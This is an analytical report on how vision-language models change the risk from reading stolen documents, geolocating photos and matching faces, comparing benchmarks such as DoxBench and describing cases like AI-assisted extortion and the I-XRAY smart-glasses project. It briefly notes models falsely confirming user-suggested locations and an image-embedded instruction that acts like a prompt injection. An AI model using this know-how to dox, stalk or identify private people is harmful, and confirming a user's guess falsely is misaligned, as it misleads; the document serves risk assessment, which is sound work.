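Any literate person can read a stolen payslip, so a model adds almost nothing to the risk from a single file, but it increases the number of files someone can afford to read. A person who spends two minutes on each file needs about 3,300 hours to read 100,000 of them, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work. At $15 an hour, that costs $50,000, or 50 cents a file.

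A model's cost depends on how many tokens it reads and writes:

cost per file = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose a three-page file and its instructions take 5,000 input tokens, and the extracted record takes 500 output tokens. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each file costs 1.5 cents to process, and all 100,000 cost $1,500. At ten times those prices the total would be $15,000, still less than a third of the cost of a human reader at 50 cents a file. If the model takes ten seconds per file and the user runs 100 copies at once, the job takes less than three hours.

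A model that makes mistakes can still save most of the work if a person checks the files it flags. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 files are valuable, and the model flags 80% of them along with 2% of the rest. The person then checks 800 valuable files and 1,980 worthless ones, which takes about 93 hours instead of 3,300. The thief misses 200 valuable files but probably doesn't care, whereas a lawyer who must produce every relevant document could not accept that loss.

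Cheaper reading also makes more archives worth stealing. An archive that would yield $5,000 isn't worth stealing if reading it costs $50,000, but it may be if reading it costs $1,500. Anthropic similarly argues that lower costs make previously marginal targets viable in AI-assisted intrusions generally. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Even so, a government that could once afford files only on a movement's leaders may now be able to afford files on its members.

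A new model adds less risk than the gap between $50,000 and $1,500 implies, because a thief already has other ways to avoid reading every file. Once OCR has extracted the text, keyword search is nearly free and finds any document that contains a predictable word. Small open-weight models can parse many of the remaining documents. A new model helps a thief most when layouts vary, labels are missing, or a file's value is clear only when it is read with another file.

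A developer could measure this by building a staged archive with invented people and giving it to three groups. The first would have OCR and keyword search, the second would also have a good open-weight model, and the third would have the new model. The developer would then compare how many valuable files and correct links between them each group finds per hour and per dollar. As with CAPTCHAs, one run should use a version of the model without refusal training.

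### What one page reveals about its user

Most demand for document parsing comes from ordinary office work. Accountants extract totals and tax from invoices. Archivists turn handwritten registers into catalogues that historians can search. Lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit sort through the relevant documents that each side may have to hand over, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them. Blind people need to know which figure on a letter is the amount due and which is the account number, and a transcription read aloud may not make that clear.

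People also need this skill to protect privacy. A hospital that wants to share scans safely needs a model that can find medical record numbers, as does a thief who wants the patients' details. In *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate private text in pictures so that software can cover it up. The user states what counts as private, such as names and medical record numbers, and the model returns a box around each example. Its F1 score on a set of test images was above 0.95 for all eight types of information. The researchers made those images by printing invented details over ordinary photographs, and such text is probably easier to find than the entries on a crumpled form.

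A single page rarely helps a developer tell such users apart. An accounts clerk who asks for the supplier, amount and bank details on an invoice wants to pay it, while a fraudster who asks for the same fields may want to impersonate the supplier. Hotels, banks, employers and landlords all copy details from passports, and so do identity thieves. Bayes' rule gives the size of the problem:

odds of harm after seeing the page = odds before × (chance that a harmful user sends such a page ÷ chance that a harmless user does)

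Harmful and harmless users send similar invoices, so the ratio in brackets is close to 1 and seeing the invoice hardly changes the odds that a request is harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the chance is still about one in 10,000 after the developer has looked at the invoice.

A large batch of documents is stronger evidence of misuse than a single one. A thief might be 50 times likelier than an honest user to upload thousands of unrelated people's passports overnight from a new account. But if the starting odds of harm were one in 10,000, only about one such batch in 200 would be harmful, because companies that verify identities for banks upload passports in bulk every day. The user's next request is often more informative. In the 2025 extortion case, an auditor could plausibly have asked Claude to organise financial records, but not to write a ransom note based on them. Claude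 had already read the records by the time it was asked for the note. Monitoring a whole account can connect the two requests, which a filter that checks one page at a time cannot do.

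## Testing geolocation from photographs

Most photographs don't state a location the way a payslip or passport states an address, so a model that names the place has to infer it from what the photo shows. Anyone deciding whether to release such a model needs to know how close its answers are to the true location for different kinds of photo.

### From clues to a place

Older geolocation programs are either retrieval systems or classifiers. A retrieval system compares the photo with a large collection of pictures whose locations are known and returns the location of the closest match. A classifier divides the Earth into cells and picks the one where the photo was most likely taken. According to Liu, Deng and colleagues in *Mission: Impossible* (2025), retrieval does badly in regions where the collection has few pictures, and a classifier with small cells has too little training data for each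 cell.

A vision-language model locates a photo by combining what is visible in it with geographic knowledge from its training. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made this process visible by having models list the clues in a photo before guessing where it was taken. The clues include signs and language, buildings and road markings, plants and terrain, how densely settled the area is, and anything that rules a region out. The model then narrows its guess from country to state, city, neighbourhood and street, and can search the web to check each step.

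One example photo showed a shopping street from an upper floor. The architecture and road markings suggested the United States. Three shop names were legible. Each business had several branches, but the model concluded that one development in Austin, Texas, had all three.

Models usually infer the region from large features and the street from small ones. Among the photos that Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km, 69% had signs among the clues and 66% had small street fixtures. Among those it placed only roughly, 75% had plants among the clues and 75% had climate. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted the clues that three models used into 102 categories. The ten most common included number-plate patterns, street signs and waste bins, so a recycling bin outside a house could help a model find it.

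These counts rely on the models' own explanations, which may not show how they reached an answer. *GeoRC* (2026) compares such explanations with 800 written by expert players of location-guessing games. Georgia Tech reports that the best model located 90% of the images correctly and the experts 96%, but the models' reasons were vague or missing.

### The value of precision

Testers measure the distance over the Earth's surface between the model's answer and the true location, then report the share of photos within a chosen radius r:

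accuracy at r = photos with an error of at most r ÷ all photos

Tests commonly count a guess as correct if it falls within 1 km of the true location for a street, 25 km for a city or 200 km for a region. Cutting the radius from 25 km to 1 km shrinks the search area by a factor of 625, from about 1,960 square kilometres to about 3. In a suburb with 1,000 homes per square kilometre, that would reduce the number of homes from nearly two million to about 3,100, few enough for a determined person to compare each front door with a photo.

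California's privacy law sets an even tighter limit. It treats a location as precise, and therefore sensitive, if the location places someone within a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). That circle covers almost exactly one square kilometre, which would contain 1,000 homes in the same suburb.

Some popular scores hide this difference. GeoScore, which imitates the scoring of the online game GeoGuessr, gives an error of d kilometres

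5,000 × e^(−d / 1,492.7)

points. An answer 25 km away earns 4,917 points and one 1 km away earns 4,997. A 625-fold reduction in the search area therefore adds only 80 points, less than 2% of the maximum.

Mean error can understate a model's ability to locate photographs. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash had a mean error of 521 km but a median of 9 km, because a few answers on the wrong continent raised the mean. For a release decision, the share of photographs located to within 1 km is more informative than either figure.

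### From the city to the street

In 2023, GPT-4V could usually identify the city where a photo was taken but nothing more precise. Several teams have since found that newer models can often identify the street. The broadest comparison is by Grainge and colleagues, who tested 25 models on four sets of photos with the location data removed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best. On a set chosen to resemble social media posts, in which most photos contained text, it came within 1 km of the true location 61% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60%, and the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 36%.

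GPT-4.1 did much worse on other photos. It located 19% of 3,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr to within 1 km. It located only 11.6% of 500 street-view images from around the world to within 100 km.

The 61% figure is less precise than it looks. The social media set contains 1,000 photos, but all 25 models' scores on it are whole-number percentages. This would be very unlikely if the researchers had scored every photo, so they probably scored a sample of about 100. With a sample that size, the true figure could be ten points higher or lower.

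**DoxBench.** A stalker is more likely to have a selfie or a picture of someone's home than a street-view image. Luo and colleagues therefore took 500 photos with iPhones in six areas of California, and staged more than 100 of the scenes themselves. Their benchmark, DoxBench, has three levels of privacy risk:

- Level 1 shows an identifiable person away from home, so the location reveals where that person was at one moment.
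- Level 2 shows a home or the private space around it, such as a fenced garden, with no identifiable person as the subject. The risk to the household lasts as long as it lives there.
- Level 3 shows both.

The researchers tested 13 models and 268 people recruited online, who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience with geolocation. The table's last column uses California's legal radius and counts a missing answer as a failure. The median error covers only photos that received an answer.

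| | Gave an address | Median error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 31 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

The best models were about three times as likely as the non-experts to find a photo's precise location. With three guesses per photo, GPT-5 succeeded 22% of the time.

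GPT-4o seems no better than people at locating photos, but it answered only 13% of the time. Nearly half of those answers were precise, though it had probably answered the easy ones. When the researchers told it to analyse the clues first, it answered 74% of the photos it had previously left unanswered and precisely located 11.6% of that group.

Luo and colleagues also express the results in bits, where each extra bit halves the area left to search. Apart from a small term for the act of answering, and a scaling factor, the formula is

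information = v × log₂(A / (π × m × a))

where v is the share of photos answered, A the land area of the Earth, m the median error and a the mean error. People scored 13.1 bits and GPT-5 16.3. The difference of 3.2 bits means a search area roughly nine times smaller.

Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points from Level 1 to Level 2, and by almost three more at Level 3, so homes were harder to find than public places. This is only partly reassuring, because the test assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the target. A former partner may already know which city the target moved to, which makes the search much easier.

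Extra training can make a general model better at geolocation. Liu and colleagues built ETHAN, which combines a fine-tuned model with step-by-step reasoning, and tested it on 20,000 photos. It placed 28.7% of them within 1 km of the true location, 59.2% within 25 km and 91.4% within 200 km. It won 85.4% of its GeoGuessr games.

Some of ETHAN's figures are inconsistent. Given the reported share of answers within each radius, the mean error could be at most about 340 km, but the reported mean is 499 km. One of the figures may come from a different set of photos, so the accuracy scores deserve some caution.

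### Newer models and unseen photos

Shi and colleagues assembled 525 outdoor photos from around the world and removed famous landmarks and other giveaways. With the clue-listing method, Gemini 3 Flash located 25.7% of them to within 1 km, 58.5% to within 25 km and 78.9% to within 200 km. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 17.0%, 48.4% and 66.9%. Both are small, cheap models, and each photo cost less than 20 cents to locate.

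Most of those photos came from public collections, so the models may have been trained on them. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (2026), by Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, instead used unpublished pictures taken by the researchers and people they knew. Gemini 3 Pro gave the "exact position" in 66% of cases, came within 50 km in 78% and named the right country in 93%. Memorised pictures therefore can't explain all of the models' success.

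The 66% isn't comparable with accuracy at 1 km, because the researchers counted an answer as exact if it gave either the right city or the precise place. They also describe a set of 100 photos, yet nearly every percentage in their results matches a whole number of photos out of 41. If the results cover only 41 photos, the 66% could be off by about 14 points. Using new photos rules out memorised pictures but not familiar places, since thousands of other people may have photographed the same place.

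In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Its chart, *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, compares models on 6,000 photos from a public collection and includes the median error of human GeoGuessr players. The human figures come from a 2024 paper by other researchers, so the players and the models may not have been tested on the same photos.

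*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) describes a test of AI models for Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists. It reports big improvements but concludes that humans remain key. Models had recently made some basic mistakes. In an earlier Bellingcat trial, most recognised that a beach with a Ferris wheel was in the Netherlands but failed to name the town, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists.

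Models from outside the leading companies may also have this skill. In Anthropic's tests of intelligence and weapons tasks, open-weight models typically scored between the company's mid-range Sonnet models and its more powerful Mythos class.

### Why the scores disagree

| Test | Photos | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Grainge and colleagues | resembling social media posts | 61% within 1 km |
| Grainge and colleagues | Flickr, 3,000 photos | 19% within 1 km |
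| Grainge and colleagues | street views worldwide | 12% within 100 km |
| Luo and colleagues | private scenes in California | 20% within 564 m, one guess |
| Liu and colleagues | a mixed worldwide collection | 29% within 1 km |
| Shi and colleagues | ordinary outdoor scenes | 26% within 1 km |
| Di Gisi and colleagues | never published | 66% in the right city or place |

The choice of photos affects scores most. GPT-4.1 scored three times as high on the pictures resembling social media posts as on the Flickr pictures. Even street-view tests involve very different tasks. In *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 67% of street views from 60 cities. The street views used by Grainge and colleagues included rural areas, where there may be little to see but a road and some trees. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language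 Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported that many models had a median error below 300 km on an earlier street-view test with worldwide coverage.

Related photos in the test and reference sets can inflate scores even when none are exact copies. One photographer often takes many pictures on the same trip, so a retrieval system may match a test photo to another picture from that trip. *Where or Who?* (2026) compared 11 methods on 5,000 photos, with and without reference pictures by the same photographers. Accuracy dropped without those pictures, and the ranking of the methods changed.

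Tools also affect accuracy. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini for the location, it came within 1 km on 7.6% of photos. Web search raised this to 11.1%, and adding the structured analysis of clues raised it to 17.0%. At 25 km, web search alone did not help (39.2% without it, 37.5% with it), perhaps because the model could already name the city without searching.

Some testers score refusals as errors. Grainge and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had the best city accuracy of the models they tested, averaged over all four photo sets, but it located only 37% of the social-media-like photos to within 1 km. It gave no usable coordinates for a third of all photos, partly because it refused some requests, so its successor could score far higher just by answering more often.

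*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that judges how hard a photo is, and can then enlarge parts of it or look for similar pictures online. On difficult photos, the agent raised o3's country accuracy from 35.5% to 40.1% and cut the share of "unknown" answers from 45.8% to 22.6%. But when o3 alone gave an answer, it was right about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for the agent. The agent identified more countries correctly partly by guessing more often. On photos of moderate difficulty, it did slightly worse than o3 alone.

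Worldwide averages can also hide differences between regions. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) warns of larger errors in places with little training data. The 525 photos used by Shi and colleagues include 199 from North America but only 39 from Africa, so their average is weak evidence of accuracy in African towns.

To avoid most of these problems, a developer could commission new photos from many regions, including private scenes staged by volunteers. The developer would test the model with and without tools, handle refusals as in the CAPTCHA and document tests, and report the share of guesses within 1 km of the true location for each type of scene.

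To estimate how much risk a new model adds, the developer should give the same photos to the model, to people with a search engine, and to existing software. *Pinpoint* (2026) describes a retrieval system that beat previous methods on three public collections without prompting a language model. Such software lowers the risk a new model adds, though a chatbot is still easier for most people to use.

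### Uses and harms

Journalists use geolocation to check whether a video shows the place that someone claims. A model can suggest possible locations, which the journalist then compares with maps and satellite images. In a disaster, geolocation can also help responders work out where pictures were taken when the people who posted them didn't say.

Both uses require accuracy on unremarkable scenes, such as a damaged road with no shop signs. Grainge and colleagues question whether models are suitable for disaster response, because the models did best on pictures resembling social media posts. Models may also agree too readily with a location the user suggests. *GeoContext* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 109 sites in 30 cities, and identified false confirmation of location claims as a failure. A journalist who asks "Is this Aleppo?" may therefore get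 a worse answer than one who asks where the photograph was taken.

The best-known documented harm predates these models. In 2019, news organisations reported that a stalker had found a Japanese singer through a reflection in her eyes in a selfie. Shi and colleagues also cite a US government estimate that 2.7 million people were victims of stalking with technology in 2019, but that covers every kind of technology. This evidence shows that some stalkers will work hard to find a victim, but it doesn't show that vision-language models have increased stalking. The surveillance cases that Anthropic described in 2026 centred on written sources, leaked records and phone numbers. A crime involving a model might be hard to spot, since victims rarely learn how their stalkers found them.

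Other harms are plausible but, so far, mostly predictions. Privacy International lists tracking, gendered threats and commercial misuse. Liu and colleagues imagine an activist whose confidential meeting is exposed because somebody posted a photo from it. Grainge and colleagues suggest that companies could extract locations from pictures to sell advertising, which would affect many more people than stalking, though usually less severely.

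Fraudsters could also use geolocation, for example to send a fake bank alert about a suspicious payment in the town where the target is on holiday. The security company McAfee found that AI could locate 87% to 91% of a set of travel photos, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *准确率87%-91%，AI可通过图片视觉线索识别拍照地点* (2026). McAfee sells protection against scams, and travel photos are probably easier to locate than most, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday pictures.

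### Before posting a photo

A photo file often contains metadata, including the time and GPS coordinates. Removing it is worthwhile, because anyone with the file can read the coordinates without a model. But Liu and colleagues point out that social media companies may keep the metadata they strip from uploaded photos, and that the picture itself still contains clues. When Zhang and colleagues altered the metadata, o3 named the right city for 27% of photos, the same share as with the original metadata.

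Waiting until the end of a trip to post photos hides the traveller's current location, but it doesn't protect a picture of their home. Cropping out or covering street signs and house numbers helps more, though models can often use other clues. When Xu and colleagues covered the most informative clue in each photo with a white patch, o3's city accuracy fell only from 28.6% to 25.4%. When they blurred the clue instead, accuracy was 24.0%, but the blur may have been too weak for a fair test.

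Zhang and colleagues tested adding a visible notice to photos saying that geolocation is prohibited. The notice raised the share of photos for which o3 gave no location from 33% to 94%, and for the agent from 21% to 84%. Like the prompt injections described earlier, the notice is an instruction inside an image, but it protects the person in the photo. It leaves the location clues visible, so it works only if the model follows it, and it spoils the picture.

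### Editing the clues

Two methods from late 2026 replace location clues in a photograph with misleading ones. The first is GeoShift, by Shi and colleagues. A model identifies what should stay the same, such as the climate and terrain, and selects a false location that fits. It then plans a few small edits, which an image editor makes. In one example, the system changed a ship's name, two pieces of text and a flag to make a San Diego harbour scene look like Sydney. It also added a faint watermark naming Sydney.

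These edits reduced Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy within 1 km from 25.7% to 3.8%, and within 25 km from 58.5% to 12.0%. Adding consistent false clues worked much better than only removing real ones. GPT-5-mini's accuracy within 1 km fell from 17.0% to 10.9% when the researchers only removed clues, but to 2.5% with GeoShift. Protecting each photo cost about six cents when Gemini 3 Flash planned the edits. A model running on the user's own hardware could also plan them, but gave weaker protection.

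GeoCloak, Xu and colleagues' method, usually changes less of the picture. OpenAI's o3 finds the most useful small clue, and an image editor produces three versions: one without the clue, one with a replacement, and one with a new false clue. The system keeps the version that moves o3's guess furthest from its original answer. The researchers then showed the finished photos to seven other models that had no part in choosing the edits. The table gives results for o3 and four of the seven on 172 photos from DoxBench.

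| Model | Right city, before | Right city, after | Right street, before | Right street, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (chose the edits) | 28.6% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 32.2% | 9.5% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.1% | 5.3% | 10.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.6% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 0.6% |

The protection carried over well to models from other companies, probably because a false street sign misleads any model that can read it. It was weaker for broad locations, and GPT-5 still named the right country for 83% of the edited photos. In a small study, 20 volunteers judged 85% of the edited photos natural, compared with 98% of the originals.

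The protection may not last. All eight models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and a photo may stay online for years while models improve. In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the model detected that the clues contradicted one another and rejected the false ones, which a stronger model would probably do more often. An attacker who accepts several candidate locations also does better. When Shi and colleagues allowed three guesses, at least one of GPT-5-mini's guesses was within 25 km of the true location for 27% of protected photos, up from 9% with one guess. Several photos of the same home would give an attacker more to compare, especially if the edits pointed to different cities.

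Edited photos can also harm people who rely on pictures as evidence. If a witness changes the signs in a photo of a police raid to protect herself, a journalist may conclude that the raid took place somewhere else, or that the picture is fake.

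## Testing face matching

Changing the street signs in a photo does little to protect a person whose face is visible, because someone who can identify the face may find the person's employer, relatives and home town without using the background. Most people call this facial recognition, but the term covers several tasks, and a control that stops one may have no effect on the others.

### What "facial recognition" can mean

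| Task | Question | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Is there a face here, and where? | no knowledge of who anyone is |
| Face verification | Do these two pictures show the same person? | the two pictures |
| Face identification | Which of these known people is this? | a gallery of faces |
| Recall from training | Who is this? | a model that saw enough named pictures of the person |
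| Reading a name | Who is this? | text in or beside the picture |

Face detection alone doesn't reveal anyone's identity. Cameras use it to focus on faces, and editing software uses it to blur them. Verification unlocks phones and compares travellers with their passports. Identification needs a gallery, which is a collection of faces already linked to names or web pages. Whoever builds the gallery determines whom a search can find.

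A chatbot can sometimes answer "Who is this?" without a gallery of known faces. It may remember a famous face from its training data, or read the name from a caption, a conference badge or the back of a football shirt. Reading a name involves no face matching, so making a model worse at faces would not prevent it. Some tests don't separate the two skills. In MultiPriv, a benchmark of private information in images, Sun and colleagues linked documents to invented people through names as well as face pictures, so a high linking score doesn't prove that a model can match faces.

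A tester can separate these skills by showing the model each photo unchanged, then with the face covered, then with the text covered. If the model still names the person when the face is covered, the name came from the text or the setting.

### From a face to a score

A dedicated matcher first finds the face, then crops and rotates the picture so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network turns the crop into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Training on many pictures labelled with identities adjusts the network until pictures of the same person produce nearby vectors and pictures of different people produce distant ones.

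To compare two faces, the system measures how close their vectors a and b are. A common measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system reports a match if the similarity is at least some threshold T.

Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, give the standard measures of error. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that score at or above the threshold T. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below it. Raising T reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is convenient for ranking systems, but few people would want to use a system at that threshold, because a phone with an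 equal error rate of 5% would unlock for one stranger in 20.

In *Face Recognition*, a talk about the tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) describes the threshold as a policy that the system's owner sets. Apple, for example, claims that a random stranger has about a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking someone's phone with Face ID. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike, and children under 13.

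Face matching algorithms have improved a great deal. Grother compares two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 scored the pair so low that 48% of pairs of strangers would score at least as high. With algorithms from 2024 and 2025, fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score as high as the Lennon photos did.

### One face against 30 million

A false match rate of one in a million works well for a phone, which compares each face with only one owner. A search compares one face with everyone in the gallery. If the gallery holds N people, the expected number of false candidates is

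N × false match rate = 30,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 30

| Faces in the gallery | False candidates at 1 in 10,000 | False candidates at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 |
| 30 million | 3,000 | 30 |

A good system usually puts the right person at or near the top of the list if she is in the gallery. If she isn't, all 30 candidates are wrong. Reducing false candidates to one per 100 searches would require a false match rate of about one in three billion, and a threshold that strict would also miss more genuine matches.

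This calculation treats a search as 30 million independent comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page about differences in error between groups, says that some search algorithms work differently, so testers have to measure those algorithms' errors in actual searches. Real galleries also contain twins and people filed under two names, and both produce very high scores between photos labeled as different people.

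Grother distinguishes two ways of running a search. In automatic identification, the system returns only candidates who score above a strict threshold, so it may return nobody. In an investigation, the threshold is zero and the system returns, for instance, the eight closest faces for a person to review. An investigator therefore receives eight lookalikes even when the right person isn't in the gallery.

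The best dedicated systems rarely miss someone who is in the gallery. In early 2023, the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The following year, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had again come first on the 12 million mugshots and had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement is company publicity and gives no absolute error rates.

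Mugshots are posed, which makes them easier to match than most photos. Grother also tested harder photos by using them to search for his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first when searching with a photo of him in shadow, one with his head turned 90 degrees, or one taken 17 years later. He concludes that a search will succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the leading ones, the gallery contains a reasonably recent picture of the person, and the search photo is unmanipulated and of adequate quality.

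Poor photos can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels that got a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's face.

### General models on the same task

A vision-language model can verify faces without a dedicated matcher. The user supplies two pictures, and the model outputs either a yes-or-no answer on whether they show the same person or a probability that they do.

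*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested more than two dozen open models on standard sets of 6,000 pairs of face images. In half the pairs, both images showed the same person, so guessing would score 50%. A dozen models averaged within three percentage points of that. The table compares the best general model, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, with a dedicated face matcher.

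| Pairs | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photos | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| One face from the front, one in profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Very different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Photos 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |

*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025), an earlier benchmark that included closed models, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also had considerable room for improvement on face tasks. Its questions were multiple-choice, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of dedicated matchers.

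Newer models are much better at matching faces. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open general models and three dedicated matchers on 200,000 pairs of photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the web photo collection also used in the table's first row. The last two columns below show the share of genuine matches each system missed when its threshold wrongly accepted one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

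| System | Equal error rate | Missed at 1 in 1,000 | Missed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace (dedicated) | 5.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 1.3% | 6.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 1.5% | 15.5% | 42.7% |
| Ovis 2.6, 30B | 3.0% | 36.9% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3, 8B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 63.6% |

All four general models had lower equal error rates than AdaFace, the dedicated face matcher, but that result is probably misleading. AdaFace missed about 6% of genuine pairs however strict the threshold, which suggests that it wasn't given a usable image of one of the faces. The matcher tested by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, which used AdaFace's training method, made almost no errors on photos from the same collection. The automatic cropping may sometimes have selected the wrong face. This is a more likely explanation than wrong labels, which would have caused errors for Gemma too.

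The general models also had more visual information, because they received the full 250-pixel pictures while the dedicated matchers received tight 112-pixel crops. Estrada-Real and colleagues told the models to ignore clothing and background, but nobody can be sure that they did. Many people in the collection are public figures, so a model might recognise both pictures as the same politician without comparing the faces.

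The right-hand column matters more for misuse. General models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which left many pairs tied and prevented testers from setting a fine threshold. Even Gemma missed a fifth of genuine matches when the threshold allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. At that rate, a search of 30 million people would return 3,000 strangers.

Speed is another obstacle for general models. A dedicated matcher computes one vector per photo, stores it, and then only compares lists of numbers. A general model has to process every pair of photos from scratch. At ten pairs a second, searching 30 million faces would take about five weeks. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on a powerful graphics processor to run each model on part of one benchmark.

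General models are therefore a poor way to search a whole country but may be good enough for a small group. Suppose someone has a photo of a stranger and pictures of 100 employees from a company's website. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, Gemma would produce a false candidate in about one search in ten, and it would find the right person about 93% of the time if the test results carried over. Anyone could compare 100 faces by eye, so the added risk is that a model could do this for thousands of strangers.

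Models also match faces more accurately when given several photos of each person, and someone's former partner usually has many photos of them. Öztürk and colleagues averaged a model's scores over every pairing of the available pictures. Qwen2-VL-7B had an equal error rate of 8.5% on a benchmark with about 20 pictures per set, compared with 34.4% on one with fewer than four. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but Öztürk and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of pictures.

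*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested whether four models could tell if two pictures showed the same person. Given full-size pictures, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 90.0% of pairs correctly. Three small open models scored between 69.5% and 75.8%. None of the four refused, even though companies commonly train models not to name strangers. A tester should therefore check naming and matching separately, since a model that won't name someone may still confirm that two pictures show the same person.

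### Names from memory

A model can recall the name that goes with a face only if that person's pictures and name appeared together in its training data. CLIP scored 59.2% when choosing among 100 celebrity names, compared with 1% for guessing. Radford and colleagues nevertheless thought CLIP had little appeal for mass surveillance, because better dedicated systems were widely available. They were more concerned about small, specialised uses for which no dedicated system existed.

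In 2023 GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive but not people with few pictures online, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. Some later models recognise very few faces. In a pilot test reported in *VLMs Need Words* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B recognised Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures of each, but the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo in only one of four. It never recognised Lionel Messi, and twice called him Ronaldo.

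Naming the wrong person can be worse than giving no name when the person in the photo is private. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models, when tested on estimating age, seemed to identify the person first and then work out the age from memory. Given a picture of the actor Will Smith at 32, Google's Gemma 3 put his age at 50, close to his real age when its training data ended. The models also frequently assigned identities to people who weren't public figures, so someone who asks a chatbot about a stranger may get the name of an innocent lookalike.

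A test of recall should include people at several levels of fame and count wrong names separately from "I don't know". Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI tested the model with photos of celebrities, members of the US Congress and, to represent less public people, employees. Testing with new photos of volunteers with little online presence would show how often a model invents a name.

Anyone with enough labelled pictures can train an open-weight model after its release to identify people in a school, a workplace or a political group, even if faces were blurred in the original training data. *DP^2-VL* (2026) treats this further training as a threat to private photo collections and describes a test set for it, with 70 people and about 25 pictures of each.

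### I-XRAY

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed with a project called I-XRAY that a person wearing smart glasses could look at strangers and learn their names. A camera in commercially available glasses captured the faces, an existing face search service found web pages with matching pictures, and a language model picked out names and other details from those pages. Public databases supplied more details, in some cases a home address and phone number.

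The students tested the system on some people who didn't know about it, according to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*. One of the people they approached was Kashif Hoda, who was boarding a train at Harvard Square. WBUR (2025) reports that a young man said he recognised Hoda and mentioned his work, but the train doors closed before Hoda could ask how he knew him. Hoda found out a month later from a viral video.

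The face search service did all the matching. *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024) reports using the language model only to extract information from the pages the service found. It adds that the project would be just as dangerous without smart glasses, because a hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have the same effect.

I-XRAY would still have worked if the language model's developer had trained it to refuse every question about faces or removed its ability to see images, because the model received text. The model did save labour. A person could have found the name by reading the search results, but not during a short conversation on a station platform. Document parsing saves a thief with a stolen archive the same kind of labour.

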